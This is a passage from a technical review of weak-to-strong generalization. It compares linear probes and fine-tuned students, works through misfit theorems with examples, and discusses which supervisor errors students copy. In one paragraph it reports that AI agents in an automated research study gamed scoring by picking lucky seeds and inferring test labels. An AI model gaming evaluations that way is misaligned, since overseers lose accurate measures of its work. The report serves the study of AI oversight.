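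The same formula applies to probes and fine-tuned models because it changes only the error term, which both use. In fine-tuning, it raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary loss with smaller students. EleutherAI's small and uncertain gain fits this pattern, since its two models were much closer in size.

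Bootstrapping trains a chain of models, each on labels from the one before. Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. This improved the fine-tuned students on chess, especially the larger ones. The gains were small on the language tasks, and there were none on the preference data. Bootstrapping carried over to fine-tuning, but its benefit was clear only on chess, which has a different kind of output from the yes-or-no questions in the published probe runs.

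Two other losses helped in preliminary probe experiments, but in fine-tuning they generally did worse than the confidence loss above. Both penalise predictions near 0.5, one through the squared distance from 0.5 and the other through the entropy, which is highest at 0.5. EleutherAI also tried an entropy penalty on its LoRA students and found no convincing improvement over the ordinary loss.

One possible reason is the size of the gradients. Per unit of α, an entropy penalty pushes the score away from zero with a strength of |s| p(1 − p), which vanishes at p = 0.5. At p = 0.55 the strength is about 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the confidence loss if its threshold is 0.5. A weak push might add up over a probe's 200 passes through the data but not over the two passes of fine-tuning. This is a guess that the experiments don't test.

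Probes therefore look useful for finding candidate methods, which still need testing with full fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues also do not say how many methods failed on probes and were never tested with full fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell how often probes would have ruled out a method that works with full fine-tuning.

### Evidence from newer models

Later studies used newer models, but they provide more evidence about each procedure separately than about which is more accurate. For example, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) follows EleutherAI's set-up to test fine-tuning on 15 language tasks with 12 pairs of models. The supervisors have one to three billion parameters and the students seven to nine billion. The students are fine-tuned with a confidence-weighted objective.

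The evidence is better on whether the two procedures follow the same trends. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) kept the strong model fixed and varied the weak model supervising it. They used the two models' representations to compute a single number, which measures how much the strong model's main features cover that the weak model's main features miss. Their theory predicts that the strong model will make more errors when this number is large, because it can learn the weak model's mistakes in what those weaker features miss.

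They tested the prediction on both kinds of student. For the frozen kind, they trained linear classifiers on text embeddings from NV-Embed-v2, with 22 other embedding models as supervisors and two datasets of moral judgements. For fine-tuning, they trained all of Qwen-7B on labels from 28 smaller language models, with three datasets that included science questions and product reviews. The number correlated strongly with the student's error in both cases.

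This supports the OpenAI finding that probes and fine-tuned students respond similarly to supervisors. It does not show that they are equally accurate, because the models and tasks were different. The measure was less natural for fine-tuning because fine-tuning has no fixed representation. Xue and colleagues used activations from all layers of the pretrained model, after the last layer alone gave worse results. The measure also has adjustable settings, which may make a strong correlation easier to obtain.

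Yao and colleagues report that their best students on the Pythia and OLMo models matched or exceeded the accuracies in earlier weak-to-strong studies. But it is unclear whether those students count as fine-tuned models or as probes, and the earlier studies used other models, so the result can't show whether probes or fine-tuning is more accurate.

The largest recent gains come from agents that Wen and colleagues ran in 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent a combined 800 hours looking for ways to raise the PGR of Qwen3-4B-Base, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as its supervisor. They raised PGR on chat preferences from the researchers' 0.23 to 0.97. Wen and colleagues do not explain how the 0.97 method works, but they describe five others, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. All five end by training the student's weights rather than leaving its representation frozen.

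Three of them do use the frozen model to decide which labels to trust:

- The method that scored 0.93 fits a probe to the model's activations without using any labels. It looks for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two responses in a pair swap places, and it gives more weight to training examples on which this probe and the supervisor agree. The student then trains on the reweighted data, with LoRA.
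- A method that scored 0.78 asks the frozen model which response it prefers, using several prompts. It combines those preferences with an estimate of how often the supervisor is wrong, and fine-tunes on the corrected labels.
- A method that scored 0.75 keeps half of the training examples. It prefers those whose weak labels a logistic probe can predict from the frozen activations and whose nearest neighbours have the same label, and also considers how close the neighbours are and how uncertain the supervisor is.

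The last of these closely resembles the filtering that did not help EleutherAI. The agents' version discards far more data and combines several signals, which may explain the different result. But the agents could also submit unlimited sets of predictions for scoring, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned their test set into a validation set. Some agents picked lucky random seeds or worked out test labels from changes in the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Even without cheating, repeated scoring favours methods that happen to suit one dataset. Wen and colleagues also do not report how the probe-based methods would score without their probes, so it is unclear how much the frozen representation contributed.

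In tests on other data, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, while the second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. The production-scale trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of preferences for helpful responses, and its half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method in that trial the agents' most effective, but the technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The frozen model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences, which made the model choose A or B in a single step, was too simple.

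## Why a student limited to a readout can beat its supervisor

Burns and colleagues trained their DINO probes only to reproduce AlexNet's labels, yet the probes became more accurate than AlexNet. One explanation is that a frozen representation limits which answers a linear probe can give, so the probe can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes if they lie outside that limit. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur turned this idea into a theorem for tasks with numerical answers, such as predicting how well a molecule dissolves.

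### The misfit inequality

Write T(x) for the correct answer to an input x, V(x) for the supervisor's answer and S(x) for the student's. For any two functions A and B, let d(A, B) be the average of (A(x) − B(x))² over all inputs. The supervisor's error is then d(V, T) and the student's error is d(S, T). The misfit is d(S, V), the error that the student still makes on the weak labels after training on them. The theorem is

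d(S, T) ≤ d(V, T) − d(S, V)

In words, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit. Charikar and colleagues assume that the representation is fixed and that training finds the readout with the smallest possible misfit. They also make two assumptions about the set of functions that the student can learn:

- The set is convex, meaning that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. Linear readouts satisfy this, because averaging two of them gives a linear readout with averaged weights.
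- The set contains the correct function T. This is realisability.

They assume nothing about the supervisor, whose mistakes may be random or systematic.

In the proof, each function is a point in space, and d is the squared distance between points. The student S is the point in its allowed set closest to V, so it is the projection of V onto that set. The inner product ⟨A, B⟩ is the average of A(x)B(x).

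1. Take a number λ between 0 and 1. The point S + λ(T − S) lies on the straight line from S to T. Both ends are in the allowed set, so by convexity this point is too.
2. No allowed point is closer to V than S is, so d(S + λ(T − S), V) ≥ d(S, V).
3. Expanding the left side, cancelling d(S, V) and dividing by λ gives 2⟨T − S, S − V⟩ + λ d(S, T) ≥ 0.
4. This holds however small λ is, so ⟨T − S, S − V⟩ cannot be negative.
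5. Since T − V = (T − S) + (S − V), the supervisor's error is d(V, T) = d(S, T) + d(S, V) + 2⟨T − S, S − V⟩. Dropping the last term, which is at least zero, gives the theorem.

The triangle formed by T, S and V has an angle of at least 90 degrees at S. The side from V to T is therefore the longest, and its square is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, with equality at 90 degrees (Pythagoras's theorem).

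### A three-dimensional example

Suppose every model's answers are a mixture of three independent patterns, scaled so that d is the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. The truth is (1, 0, 0) and the supervisor is (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). The student's representation lacks the third pattern, so its third coordinate is always 0.

The closest this student can get to its supervisor is (0.8, 0.3, 0). The student's error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, while the supervisor's is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.38. The difference, 0.25, is exactly the misfit. The student keeps the supervisor's mistakes in the first two coordinates because it can represent them.

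| Truth | Coordinates the student can use | Trained student | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | First two | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| (1, 0, 0) | All three | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| (1, 0, 0.4) | First two | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| (1, 0, 0.4) | All three | (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

A student that can use all three coordinates copies its supervisor and gains nothing. A restricted student's gain can exceed the misfit if the allowed set has a boundary. For example, if the student's second coordinate cannot go above 0.1, training gives (0.8, 0.1, 0). The misfit is then 0.29, while the error falls by 0.33 to 0.05.

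The last two rows of the table break realisability by moving the truth to (1, 0, 0.4). The weak labels have not changed, so the restricted student is the same as before, but it is now worse than its supervisor because it discards a coordinate that was mostly right. Even with correct labels it could only reach (1, 0, 0), whose error of 0.16 is still above the supervisor's 0.14. More generally, if the truth's third coordinate is c, the restricted student's error is lower than the supervisor's by 0.25 − c, so the restriction helps only when c is below 0.25.

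Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem for cases like this. If the best function the student can learn has an error of ε, the bound on the student's error rises by a term of order √ε, plus two terms that shrink as the number of weakly labelled examples grows. Because of the square root, even a small ε can weaken the guarantee substantially. In the example, the √ε term is 2 × √0.25 × √0.16 = 0.4, which is more than the misfit. If ε were only 0.01, the term would still be 0.1.

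Realisability probably often fails for language models, because many tasks are not fully linear in the final activations, as the ten-point gap between OpenAI's probes and fine-tuned models suggests. A probe trained on weak labels can still beat its supervisor if the part of those labels it cannot fit is mostly error. It will do worse than its supervisor if the supervisor has learned a part of the task that a linear probe cannot read from the frozen activations.

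### From squared error to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification and cross-entropy, which the original theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to Bregman divergences. These are measures of difference built from a strictly convex function φ:

D(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − ∇φ(b) · (a − b)

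D is the gap at a between φ and its tangent at b. If φ(a) is the sum of the squared entries of a, then D is the squared distance between a and b. If φ(a) is the sum of aᵢ log aᵢ and a and b are probability distributions, then D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(a‖b). Unlike squared distance, KL can change when a and b are swapped.

Assuming realisability, a convex set of functions and a mild technical condition, Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove that, averaged over inputs,

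D(T, S) ≤ D(T, V) − D(S, V)

For KL, this means that the student's cross-entropy on the correct answers is lower than the supervisor's by at least KL(S‖V). The student has to be trained to minimise this reverse KL, whereas ordinary cross-entropy training minimises KL(V‖S).

Reverse KL makes it hard for the supervisor to overturn a student's confident answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. For a student prediction p and a weak label y, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the student's score is p − y. The gradient of reverse KL is p(1 − p) times the difference between the log-odds of p and of y. With a weak label of 0.2, a prediction of 0.9 gives a gradient of about 0.32 under reverse KL, compared with 0.7 under the ordinary loss. At a prediction of 0.99, the gradients are about 0.06 and 0.79.

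Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently prove the same inequality for reverse KL. They present it as a guarantee for a well-pretrained model when only the last linear layer is trained, again assuming realisability and a convex set. A second version allows for a finite sample and imperfect realisability, but adds error terms that include √ε. They explain that their proof does not extend to the ordinary direction of KL without a further assumption.

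This guarantee is hard to apply to an ordinary probe because the set has to be convex in the student's output probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that a linear readout followed by a sigmoid does not give a convex set. Suppose one probe's probability jumps from 0 to 1 at x = −1 and another's jumps at x = 1. Their average stays at about 0.5 between the two points, and no single probe can produce that plateau. The probe's training loss is still convex in its weights, but this does not make the set convex.

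Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by training k logistic probes on the same representation and having the student output a weighted average of their probabilities. The gain is at least the misfit, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. This result still requires realisability, as well as predictions that stay away from 0 and 1, which a penalty on large weights can ensure. However, the training problem is no longer convex in the weights.

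An ordinary logistic probe does satisfy a related identity. At the minimum of its unpenalised loss, the averages of (S − V)h(x) and of S − V are both zero. If the log-odds of the correct probability are also a linear function of h(x), writing out the logarithms gives

KL(S‖T) = KL(V‖T) − KL(V‖S)

averaged over inputs. Here the gain equals the misfit that ordinary training minimises. However, this version measures error in the reverse direction, which makes it infinite for any input whose correct answer is certain. It is useful only for tasks in which the truth is itself a probability.

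These guarantees also apply to the loss, not accuracy. A student can have lower cross-entropy than its supervisor just by being less overconfident, even if it gives the same answers.

Yao and colleagues tested the losses on two preference datasets, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL gave a more accurate student than ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of models and dataset. The students trained with reverse losses matched or beat their supervisors in 10 of the 12. Reverse KL's advantage over ordinary KL was small for the larger Qwen2.5 models. With a 3B supervisor and a 7B student, for example, accuracy on the harmlessness data was 95.3% with reverse KL and 95.1% with ordinary KL.

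The difference was larger when Yao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the weak labels. With 30% of them swapped and the smallest GPT-2 model supervising the next size up, the student reached 90.0% accuracy with reverse KL and 81.7% with ordinary KL. With half swapped, reverse KL did worse, at 45.4% against 54.0%. These single runs suggest that the reverse loss can help a student resist label errors, but comparing the two losses' accuracy does not test whether the gain is at least the misfit.

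### What the theorems imply for full fine-tuning

The original theorem sometimes covers full fine-tuning. In the linear regime, the set of functions the student can learn is convex, so the squared-error inequality applies if the set contains the true function and training finds the best fit.

The guaranteed gain may still be very small. Because the set has so many more features than a probe, it is more likely to contain the truth, but also more likely to contain the supervisor's exact answers. If it contains those answers, the best-fitting student copies the supervisor, and both misfit and gain are zero. With a probe, the limits that create misfit may also exclude the truth.

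Once fine-tuning leaves the linear regime, the set of functions the student can learn is generally not convex, and realisability alone no longer guarantees that the student will do at least as well as its supervisor. In the earlier example, the truth is (1, 0, 0) and the supervisor is (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). If the student can learn only the truth and (0.8, 0.3, 1), training selects the second because it is closer to the supervisor, at a squared distance of 0.25 against 0.38. The student's error is then 1.13, about three times the supervisor's. If the student could also learn weighted averages of the two functions, its error would be about 0.35, slightly better than the supervisor's. A real network can learn far more than two functions, but the theorem does not rule out a similar result.

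Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove both convexity and realisability. They average over the randomness in training the supervisor and student as well as over inputs. Their inequality has an extra term, which for squared error is

2 × √(student's error) × √(average squared distance between S and M)

M is the average of all the supervisors that could have led to the same student. If the student matches M but not its own supervisor, the extra term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. If the student copies its supervisor perfectly, the extra term and the misfit are both zero, so there is no gain.

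This describes how a fine-tuned student could improve, but it does not guarantee that training will achieve it, and M is normally impossible to compute. Xu and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes in a case that is again a readout, fitted by ridge regression to frozen random features. As the dimension grows, the supervisor's average prediction approaches zero but its random variation does not, so the student gains by dropping noise.

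Their experiments do use full fine-tuning of GPT-2 and Qwen models. As a stand-in for M, they averaged the predictions of several supervisors trained on separate data. Students trained on the averaged labels had a lower test loss than students with a single supervisor, and larger students came closer to that loss even with one supervisor. This fits the theory, but averaging also improves the labels, which would help most students anyway.

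Results for reverse losses in the same experiments were more mixed. Reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of models on the helpfulness data, but for only one of the six on the harmlessness data. With Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B on harmlessness, the reverse loss scored 94.9% and the ordinary loss 96.0%. These results don't contradict the reverse-KL theorem, because its assumptions may not hold in these runs, but they do show that reverse cross-entropy doesn't reliably improve on the ordinary loss.

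*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any student's gain, however it is trained, is at most a constant times √KL(V‖S). A student that imitates its supervisor almost perfectly therefore cannot be much better than it. In practice this limit is very loose. The constant depends on the smallest probability that the models output, and even in the tighter version from the reverse-KL paper, the constant is about 1,400 when that probability is 0.001. A misfit of one millionth would then permit a gain of 1.4 in cross-entropy, twice the loss from guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task.

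Fine-tuned students can still beat their supervisors, partly because training usually stops before they fit the weak labels as closely as they can. The projection theorems describe only the end point of training. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a small convolutional network that learns its own features from a linear supervisor. They find that with plentiful data the network corrects labels early in training but can get worse later. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats misfit as one of several properties sufficient for improvement, alongside explanations that depend on when training stops.

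### Whether measured misfit predicts the gain

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) summarises the original result as a larger misfit meaning a larger improvement. This would be useful because measuring misfit requires no correct answers. The evidence supports this relationship best when the theorem's assumptions nearly hold.

Charikar and colleagues first tested the predicted link between gain and misfit on artificial data, where a random five-layer network defined the correct representation. They pretrained a two-layer network as the supervisor and an eight-layer one as the student, then froze both and fitted linear readouts for 100 new tasks. The student's gain over its supervisor almost exactly equalled the misfit between them, even though the student's learned representation was imperfect. The gain also tracked the misfit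 when they passed each readout through a sigmoid or another non-linear function, which makes the set of functions available to the student non-convex. The representation was still frozen in that test, so it provides little evidence about full fine-tuning.

They then reversed the roles, so that the model with the better representation supervised the one with the worse representation. The misfit now matched the accuracy the student lost. Something similar happened without a deliberate swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer network then learned a worse representation than the two-layer one, and its misfit again corresponded to a loss. A bigger model is therefore not necessarily the strong one in the theorem's sense.

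In tests on real data, the student was a pretrained chemistry model and the supervisors were much smaller models, and the gain again followed the misfit. Supervisor error minus misfit, the supposed upper bound on the student's error, was also used to choose among students trained by different supervisors, by picking the student with the lowest value. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students, but that student's error was 1.07, above its bound of 0.90. The rule picked the best student on one of two other datasets, where some of the bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The ranking was often useful even though the bound did not hold numerically.

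Mulgund and Pabbaraju found similar results in classification. They used GPT-2 as the supervisor and three larger GPT-2 models as students, averaging 100 probes on each frozen student. On all four language datasets, the students had a lower test loss than the supervisor, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. They saw the same trend with AlexNet supervising the DINO models, and on ImageNet their version of the transformer student beat the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues obtained with a single probe.

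In these experiments the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, although the theorem requires it to be at least as large, apart from the error for finite k. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the discrepancy to a failure of realisability, because their students had a noticeable test loss even when trained on correct labels. When they replaced the correct answers with the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels, gain and misfit agreed much more closely. This is a fair test of the mathematics, but it measures progress towards the best probe rather than towards the correct answers.

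Misfit alone is not enough to tell whether a student will beat its supervisor. In the three-dimensional example, the restricted student, its supervisor and their misfit of 0.25 are the same whether the truth is (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 0.4), but the student's error is 0.25 lower than the supervisor's in the first case and 0.15 higher in the second. The selection rule doesn't avoid this problem, because it requires the supervisor's true error, which can't be estimated without some correct labels.

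## Which supervisor errors each student copies

To beat its supervisor, a student must drop more of the supervisor's mistakes than of its correct answers. Burns and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the type of mistakes in the labels, as well as their number. Their clearest evidence came from experiments with probes, in which they held the error rate fixed and changed only the type of error.

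### Errors that a probe can and cannot reproduce

The team ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science questions, and saved its activation vector for each example. Every supervisor and student was a logistic probe on these vectors. A supervisor used only the first k entries of each vector, while a student used those and more, up to the full vector. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra entries a weight of zero. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples with correct labels, then assigned hard labels to another 13,000 examples, on which the students trained.

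The students barely improved on these supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data was limited and the probes had a light penalty on large weights.

The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped random ones until the labels were as accurate as those supervisors had been. This time the students scored substantially higher than the labels they trained on. Suppose that 30% of the labels are flipped. Among examples whose correct answer is "yes", the average label is 0.7, and among the others it is 0.3. A probe has no way to predict which labels are wrong, so its best predictions are 0.7 and 0.3, and both fall on the correct side of 0.5. In general, if ρ is the share of flipped labels and T is the correct answer (0 or 1),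 the average label is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) T

Random errors multiply the difference between "yes" and "no" by 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.4 here, and reverse it only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the pattern is still correct, but the student needs more examples to find it.

A last version combined systematic and random errors. The supervisor used the first 300 entries, and the researchers flipped some of its labels at random. A student with the full vector roughly recovered the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. It averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This may explain why adding random noise to ordinary weak labels did not make students more accurate in a separate test, although it made them match the weak labels less closely, especially early in training.

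The SciQ experiment is an extreme case because the student's input contained everything the supervisor used. A real supervisor is a different model, and the student's activations may not contain the features behind the supervisor's errors.

### What agreement reveals about copying

For yes-or-no tasks, student-supervisor agreement has a simple relationship to accuracy. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the student matches, and e the share of its errors that the student copies. Then

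student accuracy = a c + (1 − a)(1 − e)

agreement = a c + (1 − a) e

Since c cannot exceed 1, e must be at least (agreement − a) / (1 − a). If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student has copied at least a third of its errors. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives

agreement − student accuracy = (1 − a)(2e − 1)

so agreement is lower than the student's accuracy exactly when the student copies fewer than half of the errors.

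In the fine-tuning experiments, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. This held for every model size on the language tasks, chess and the preference data, so fine-tuned students also copy errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on examples that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, that means the student copied fewer than half of its supervisor's errors.

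### How fine-tuned students learn the errors

Fine-tuned students can learn a supervisor's errors quickly. On the preference data, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse well before finishing one pass through the data. They had not yet seen any example twice, so they must have learned some regularity in the errors that carried over to new examples, rather than just memorising individual labels. When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

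If Burns and colleagues had stopped each run at its best accuracy on the correct answers, PGR on the preference data would have been about 5 percentage points higher. On the language tasks, it would have been about 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than with stopping based on agreement with held-out weak labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore captured only about a third of the possible improvement. The possible improvements are probably slightly smaller than these figures, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

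The confidence loss reduced this problem. On language tasks with a large gap between the models, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 points with the ordinary loss, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

How quickly a student starts to copy errors also depends on which examples are mislabelled. In another set of runs, apparently with ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers constructed labels with the same error rate as a real weak model, placing the errors on random examples, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on examples that were especially hard or easy for the ceiling model. Students learned the errors on long prompts much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

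Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them and trained on the same objective. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data.

That advantage almost vanished when every prompt revealed the supervisor's answer. Even with the confidence loss, the average PGR was only 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, so the true average could be zero. Freezing the student would probably not have helped, because a model whose prompt includes "I think this is correct" is likely to represent that judgement in a form that a linear probe can read.

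Some large students fine-tuned on labels from very weak supervisors solved fewer chess puzzles than the same pretrained models did without fine-tuning.

### The errors that a readout passes on

Xue and colleagues provide a theory of which errors a linear readout copies. Their supervisor and student each train a readout on a fixed representation, using squared error and a penalty on large weights. The theory splits each representation into a principal part, where patterns in the training data closely match those in new data, and a remainder. The remainder is faint and spread over many directions, so what a readout learns from it has little effect on new inputs.

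Let y be the list of correct answers on the student's n training inputs. The matrix P_w keeps roughly the part of any such list that the supervisor can express through its principal representation, and P_s does the same for the student. Their main theorem compares the weakly trained student with the same model trained on correct labels. The average squared difference between their predictions on new inputs is approximately

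‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

I − P_w removes what the supervisor can learn and leaves its errors. P_s then keeps the part of those errors that the student can express, which is the part the student copies.

Suppose that a supervisor judges whether film reviews are positive but cannot detect sarcasm. If sarcasm is prominent in the strong model's representation, the student can learn the pattern in the supervisor's errors on sarcastic reviews. It may then label sarcastic praise as positive, even though it has the information to avoid the mistake. The student would mostly avoid errors that come from a peculiarity of the supervisor with no counterpart in the strong model's principal representation.

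The paper includes a small example that can be solved exactly. The correct answer y is a normal random variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's useful feature is a noisy version of it,

√0.6 y + √0.4 ζ

where ζ is independent noise, also with variance 1. The student's useful feature is y itself. Each model also has a large number of faint random features. With enough data, the supervisor's prediction is close to 0.6y + 0.49ζ, so its error is −0.4y + 0.49ζ. The average square of this is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student copies the −0.4y, which it can express, but the noise ζ has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. Its error is therefore only 0.16.

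In this example, the student's misfit to the weak labels is close to zero on its training inputs, because it uses the faint features to reproduce ζ there. On new inputs the misfit is 0.24, which equals the student's improvement over the supervisor. Someone who measured misfit only on the training inputs would wrongly conclude that the student had not improved on the supervisor.

The error the student copies here is also fairly harmless. It makes the student's predictions too small but leaves their signs unchanged. If the task were only to predict whether y is positive, the student would almost always be right, while the supervisor would be wrong about 22% of the time.

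The theorem describes how far the student falls short of its own ceiling, not how much it gains over its supervisor. It assumes squared error and a fixed representation. Even so, the measure that Xue and colleagues derived from it tracked student error in classification and in full fine-tuning of Qwen-7B. It also correlated strongly with student error on three chemistry datasets, where they used 150 small models to supervise readouts on MolBERT, a frozen chemistry model. There, the measure explained differences that model size did not, because some small supervisors produced better students than larger ones, probably because they had been pretrained for longer. These tests compare total errors, so they do not directly confirm that students copied the particular mistakes the theory predicts.

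### Fitting every wrong label and still generalising

In the SciQ experiment, students that could reproduce their supervisor mostly did. But Wu and Sahai prove that a student can approach 100% accuracy on new inputs even when it can represent its supervisor exactly and fits every weak label in its training data, including the wrong ones.

The supervisor trains on n correct labels and then labels m further examples for the student, where m is larger than n. Both models are linear classifiers with far more features than training examples, and both use the smallest weights that fit every label. The correct answer is determined by one feature, which belongs to a small group with high variance. The supervisor has some of the student's features, but the one that determines the answer stands out less among them.

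After training, the student's score on a new input behaves like λ times the true signal plus independent noise. With the signal and the noise scaled to have variance 1, its accuracy is

½ + arctan(λ) / π

This gives 53% for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10. Each weak label is only slightly better than a guess, but the signal from many labels accumulates in the correct feature. The supervisor's mistakes spread over a huge number of faint features, where they do less damage.

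The theorem gives a threshold for m below which the student's accuracy approaches 50% as n grows, and above which it approaches 100%. For example, one allowed choice of parameters gives the student n² features and puts the threshold at n^1.1 weak labels, with the theorem applying up to n^1.3 labels. With n = 1,000, that would mean a million features, a threshold of about 2,000 labels and an upper limit of about 8,000. The theorem describes only growth rates, so the actual numbers could be quite different.

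The sharp threshold also depends on the correct answer lining up with one of the prominent features. Wu and Sahai note that this is rare in practice and that accuracy would otherwise move between intermediate levels. Even their simulations, with n = 50, showed gradual improvement as they added weak labels.

They expect the student to imitate its supervisor if the weak labels greatly outnumber the features. That may be why their result differs from the SciQ experiment, where the 13,000 labels could easily have outnumbered the entries in the activation vector. They also expect imitation, given enough labels, if the supervisor's mistakes follow a direction that is moderately prominent in the student's features. They have not proved either prediction, but if both are right, a student copies an error it can represent only if the error is prominent enough, or the labels numerous enough, for the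 student to learn it as a general pattern.

A probe can express fewer of the supervisor's errors than a fine-tuned student can, but it could copy some of them more reliably. In the linear regime, a fine-tuned model may have billions of tangent features and only tens of thousands of weak labels, while a probe on 4,000 activations with 50,000 labels has more than ten labels per feature. When the probe can express an error, it therefore has fewer unused directions in which to fit that error harmlessly.

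The theorem also bears on a more pessimistic argument by Somerstep and colleagues (2024). According to Wu and Sahai, Somerstep and colleagues treat weak-to-strong training as transfer learning and argue that simply fine-tuning on weak labels tends not to work. They focus instead on in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Wu and Sahai show that fine-tuning can succeed under suitable conditions, at least while it stays close to linear. The pessimistic argument is more convincing when labels are plentiful and the student can easily express the supervisor's errors, because a student that keeps fitting such labels will become more like its supervisor.

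### When to stop training a readout

The length of training also affects what a probe copies. Consider a readout that starts at zero and trains by gradient descent on squared error, and split its features into uncorrelated directions. If a direction has variance v, then after training time t the readout has learned a share

1 − e^(−vt)

of what the weak labels contain in that direction. High-variance directions therefore come first. Whether it helps to stop early depends on whether the correct pattern or the supervisor's error has the higher variance.

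Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truth is (1, 0) and the supervisor is (1, 0.5). The supervisor's squared error is then 0.25.

| Variance of the correct direction | Variance of the error direction | Training time | Student | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | (0.95, 0.13) | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 | (1.00, 0.48) | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | (0.26, 0.48) | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 30 | (0.95, 0.50) | 0.25 |

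When the correct direction has higher variance than the error direction, stopping training at time 3 removes most of the supervisor's error, and training longer brings it back. When the error direction has higher variance, stopping early makes the result worse because the student learns the error first.

Medvedev and colleagues (2025) study early stopping in random-feature networks, which have a frozen, random first layer and a trained readout. Citing that work, Liu, Dong and Lei (2026) say in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* that when a representation has a few strong directions and a long, even tail of weak ones, the student needs early stopping or an explicit penalty to avoid fitting noise in the weak labels. This seems to conflict with Wu and Sahai's theorem, in which the student fits every label without harm. The tail probably explains the difference.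 If it is weak enough and spread over enough directions, what the student fits there barely affects predictions on new inputs, but a shorter or stronger tail would carry some of the errors over.

Oh and colleagues prove that a good stopping time exists in their convolutional model, where the student learns its own features. They also give an upper limit on when it occurs. This limit is earlier for higher learning rates and stronger signals. It depends on properties of the data that a supervisor would not normally know, so it is not a practical rule for when to stop.

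### Spurious correlations

Some supervisor errors are systematic because the training data was misleading. In a standard example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may rely on the background and mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. Liu and colleagues analyse what happens when such a classifier supervises a stronger one.

In the theory, each input belongs to a majority group (typical background) or a minority group (unusual background). The supervisor and student each train only a linear layer on fixed features, so the theory applies to probes, and to fine-tuning only in the linear regime. Both models can express the correct answer, but the student represents the group information more efficiently and keeps it more separate from the features that determine the answer.

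The formulas are simplest when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has a very large number of weak labels. Let ℓ be the minority share in the supervisor's labelled data, u the share in the student's unlabelled data, and q the share in the test data. Apart from unavoidable noise and a common factor, the errors are

supervisor: p + (q − ℓ)² R

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)² R

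Here p, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of the groups is. R measures how far apart the two groups are in that representation.

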